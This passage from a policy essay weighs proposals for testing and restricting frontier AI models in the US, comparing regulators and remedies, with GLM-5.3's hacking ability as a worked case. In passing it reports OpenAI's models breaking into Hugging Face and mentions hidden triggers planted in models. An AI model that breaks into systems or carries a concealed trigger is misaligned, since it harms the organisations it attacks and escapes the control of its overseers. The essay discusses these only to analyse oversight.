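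The Act would also leave a loophole. Its procedure would be the only way to restrict a developer over an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and try to use the old export rules instead.

Expiry dates also become ineffective if renewal is routine. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. It helps to require new evidence for each renewal and to have someone outside the department review it. The June draft goes further and ends CAISI's legal mandate after three years. That could stop a bad institution from becoming permanent, but it would also give companies a regular chance to weaken an institution that works well.

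The government should also have to choose the narrowest measure that would work. The FRONTIER Act allows an order to cover only certain users, uses or channels, and requires the Secretary to describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must later lift any part of the order that isn't needed to prevent the danger, but doesn't have to start with the narrowest order that would work. CFIUS often lets a foreign purchase go ahead on conditions, though someone then has to check for years that the company obeys them. Companies will offer the weakest conditions they can, so the testers should judge whether a narrower measure is adequate.

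### Paying openly for industrial policy

Sometimes the real aim is a stronger American industry, which can be legitimate. In that case the government should pay for it through the budget instead of restricting competitors. Congress did this for semiconductors in 2022 with $39 billion for factories. Voters can see what such a subsidy costs. New firms can also apply for it, which is why Stigler thought industries preferred limits on entry.

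Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A subsidy for American open models would also address those reasons. The Atlantic Council similarly recommends building better American models and enforcing existing laws against fraud and theft.

Well-connected companies can easily capture subsidies, because officials may favour them. In 2025 the US government converted much of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10%, which gave it a financial reason to favour the company. Holding open competitions and publishing applicants' scores would reduce the risk but not remove it.

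### Who should run the tests?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different tester in July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private body that brokerage firms fund and that polices them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis leaves open whether the body would be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, in the text quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026). Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The tests could become compulsory once they had proved reliable.

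The leading labs would fund the proposed body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, Fortune (2026) reports. It would use capability tests to decide which models count as advanced, which is better than relying on computing power. But companies would supply most of its computers and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm controls it, but a handful of AI labs could agree among themselves much more easily. Their engineers would also know which tests a competitor was likely to fail.

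Within three days of Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all broadly want outside testing and a body that can limit access to dangerous models. These three competitors may agree because they recognise the same danger or because they all expect to pass the regulator's tests.

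A private AI body would at least need a government agency to approve any decision to block a model. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA, a private body that oversees brokerage firms, probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision, and the same limit would apply to the AI body.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would protect companies well against another letter like Lutnick's, including small companies without political connections. But a court case might take too long in an emergency, and without licences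 a developer could hire whichever evaluator was easiest to please.

| Proposal | Who tests | What could stop a release | Easiest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Auditors that CAISI licenses | Nothing directly, though violations bring fines | Developers choose lenient auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers that Commerce licenses | An emergency order from the Secretary | The Secretary favours some firms |
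| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded organisation | Nothing at first, perhaps a failed test later | Leading labs shape the tests |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Developers choose lenient evaluators |
| Testing as a condition of sale | Any of the above | A failed test closes the American market | Officials design tests that foreign models fail |
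| International agency | Neutral technical staff | National governments acting on its results | Powerful countries choose the staff or block findings |

An article in Just Security proposes allowing any model to be sold in the United States once it passes a safety test, and withdrawing it if later tests find a serious flaw. China already screens every model offered to its public, foreign or domestic, but its test checks for forbidden political content, which shows that a government can use a safety test for other purposes.

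An international agency would be hard to accuse of protecting American labs, and other governments might trust its results. According to Anthropic, Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-designed biological weapons because it would be in danger too. But such an agency could take years to set up. American law might also be an obstacle, because the June draft would keep China out of its international coalitions on AI standards unless US trade officials certified that China was following WTO rules. Until an agency exists, joint tests by national institutes can provide some of the same credibility at little cost.

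The best combination would be government-run capability tests, assigned verifiers for the largest labs, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers with earlier review by a judge. An industry body could still contribute test methods, provided it had no say over which models may be released.

### When origin matters, and when a lab is out of reach

A capability test wouldn't detect a hidden trigger or a demand for users' data, so it would be naive to ignore a model's origin altogether. Officials can ask whether the danger would remain if a company in Ohio had released the same weights. If it would, as with hacking skill, the rule should depend on capability. Otherwise, a rule based on origin can make sense for sensitive systems, but it should still meet the same requirements for evidence, a written record and an expiry date.

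Foreign labs pose a harder problem. Z.ai can publish weights in China without US approval, and attackers don't care whether a model can legally be sold in America. A compulsory test before release might therefore delay only American developers. If an American lab wanted to release an open model exactly as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, blocking it would achieve almost nothing, since anyone can already download GLM-5.3.

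The tester should therefore compare each new open model with the best one already available anywhere. This would be fair to American developers, but every reckless release abroad would loosen the rule at home. Only an agreement with China could prevent that. Tests of foreign models are still worthwhile because defenders can learn from them what attackers now have.

Tests run shortly before release also miss dangers that arise inside a lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. For misuse of an open model, however, the finished weights are the right thing to test, because they are what an attacker gets.

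### GLM-5.3 from warning to remedy

Under the procedure described here, the first warning would have been Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two weeks before the weights came out. Z.ai had a reason to boast, but a developer's statement that its own product is dangerous is enough to justify a test, so officials would have asked for early access. OpenAI's president gave a warning three days after the announcement, and officials would have entered it in the register as evidence from a competitor, along with any remedy OpenAI wanted.

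If Z.ai had refused access, the testers would have started when the weights came out, around August 28. At least two government institutes would have run the same public test and published their settings, with the second guarding against wrong settings like those that spoiled Japan's first attempt. The test takes a few days, so two or three weeks would have been enough to run it, find such mistakes and write a report. CAISI in fact published its results on September 17.

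The testers would have reported that GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits than any earlier open model, which means its marginal risk was real. They would also have listed the main doubts, such as memorised answers and the lack of any serious attack publicly traced to the model. Then they would have estimated the chance of a very damaging attack that wouldn't happen without the model.

That estimate matters a great deal for the choice of remedy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an extra attack causing $1 billion in losses within 90 days is 2%, for an expected loss of $20 million. A $5 million filter that stops a quarter of such attacks would just pay for itself. If the chance were 10%, the filter would prevent $25 million in expected losses. A $200 million ban on business use that stops one attack in twenty would prevent $1 million in expected losses in the first case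 and $5 million in the second, far less than it costs.

A separate office would then have compared the remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on attackers | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Help software makers repair flaws faster | Removes some of the flaws they would use | Start at once |
| Require American hosts to filter hacking requests | Stops those who use a hosted copy, but not those who run their own | Try for 90 days if the estimate justifies the cost |
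| Keep GLM-5.3 out of military systems and power grids | None, since this concerns hidden triggers | Assess separately |
| Ban private use of GLM-5.3 | Almost none | Reject |
| Ban all Chinese models | Almost none | Reject |

The June draft already contains a version of the first remedy. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the government could pay maintainers of important open-source software to improve its security, and large developers would have to give those maintainers access to AI models for the work. That security work could have begun during Z.ai's two-week delay, before attackers had the weights.

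The filter would apply to every hosted open model above the same score, including American ones. It would exempt verified defenders and any company that runs the model on its own machines, so Hugging Face could still have used the model to investigate a break-in. Closed labs would gain a little because hosted open models would become less convenient, and this would have to be stated in the public record. Z.ai and the American hosts could respond to the evidence, using a security-cleared lawyer for any secret part.

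If the filter had started on September 18, it would have expired on December 17. Officials could have renewed it only with new evidence, such as attacks traced to hosted copies of GLM-5.3. If almost all attackers had turned out to run their own copies, officials would have had to remove the filter.

Under this procedure, Airbnb could have kept using Qwen to answer its customers, and DoorDash wouldn't have had to replace anything. A ban on Chinese models would have taken those models away from both companies and left an American open model as dangerous as GLM-5.3 legal. Anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 to attack a bank would still have it either way, but under this procedure the bank would have had earlier warning and more help with its repairs.
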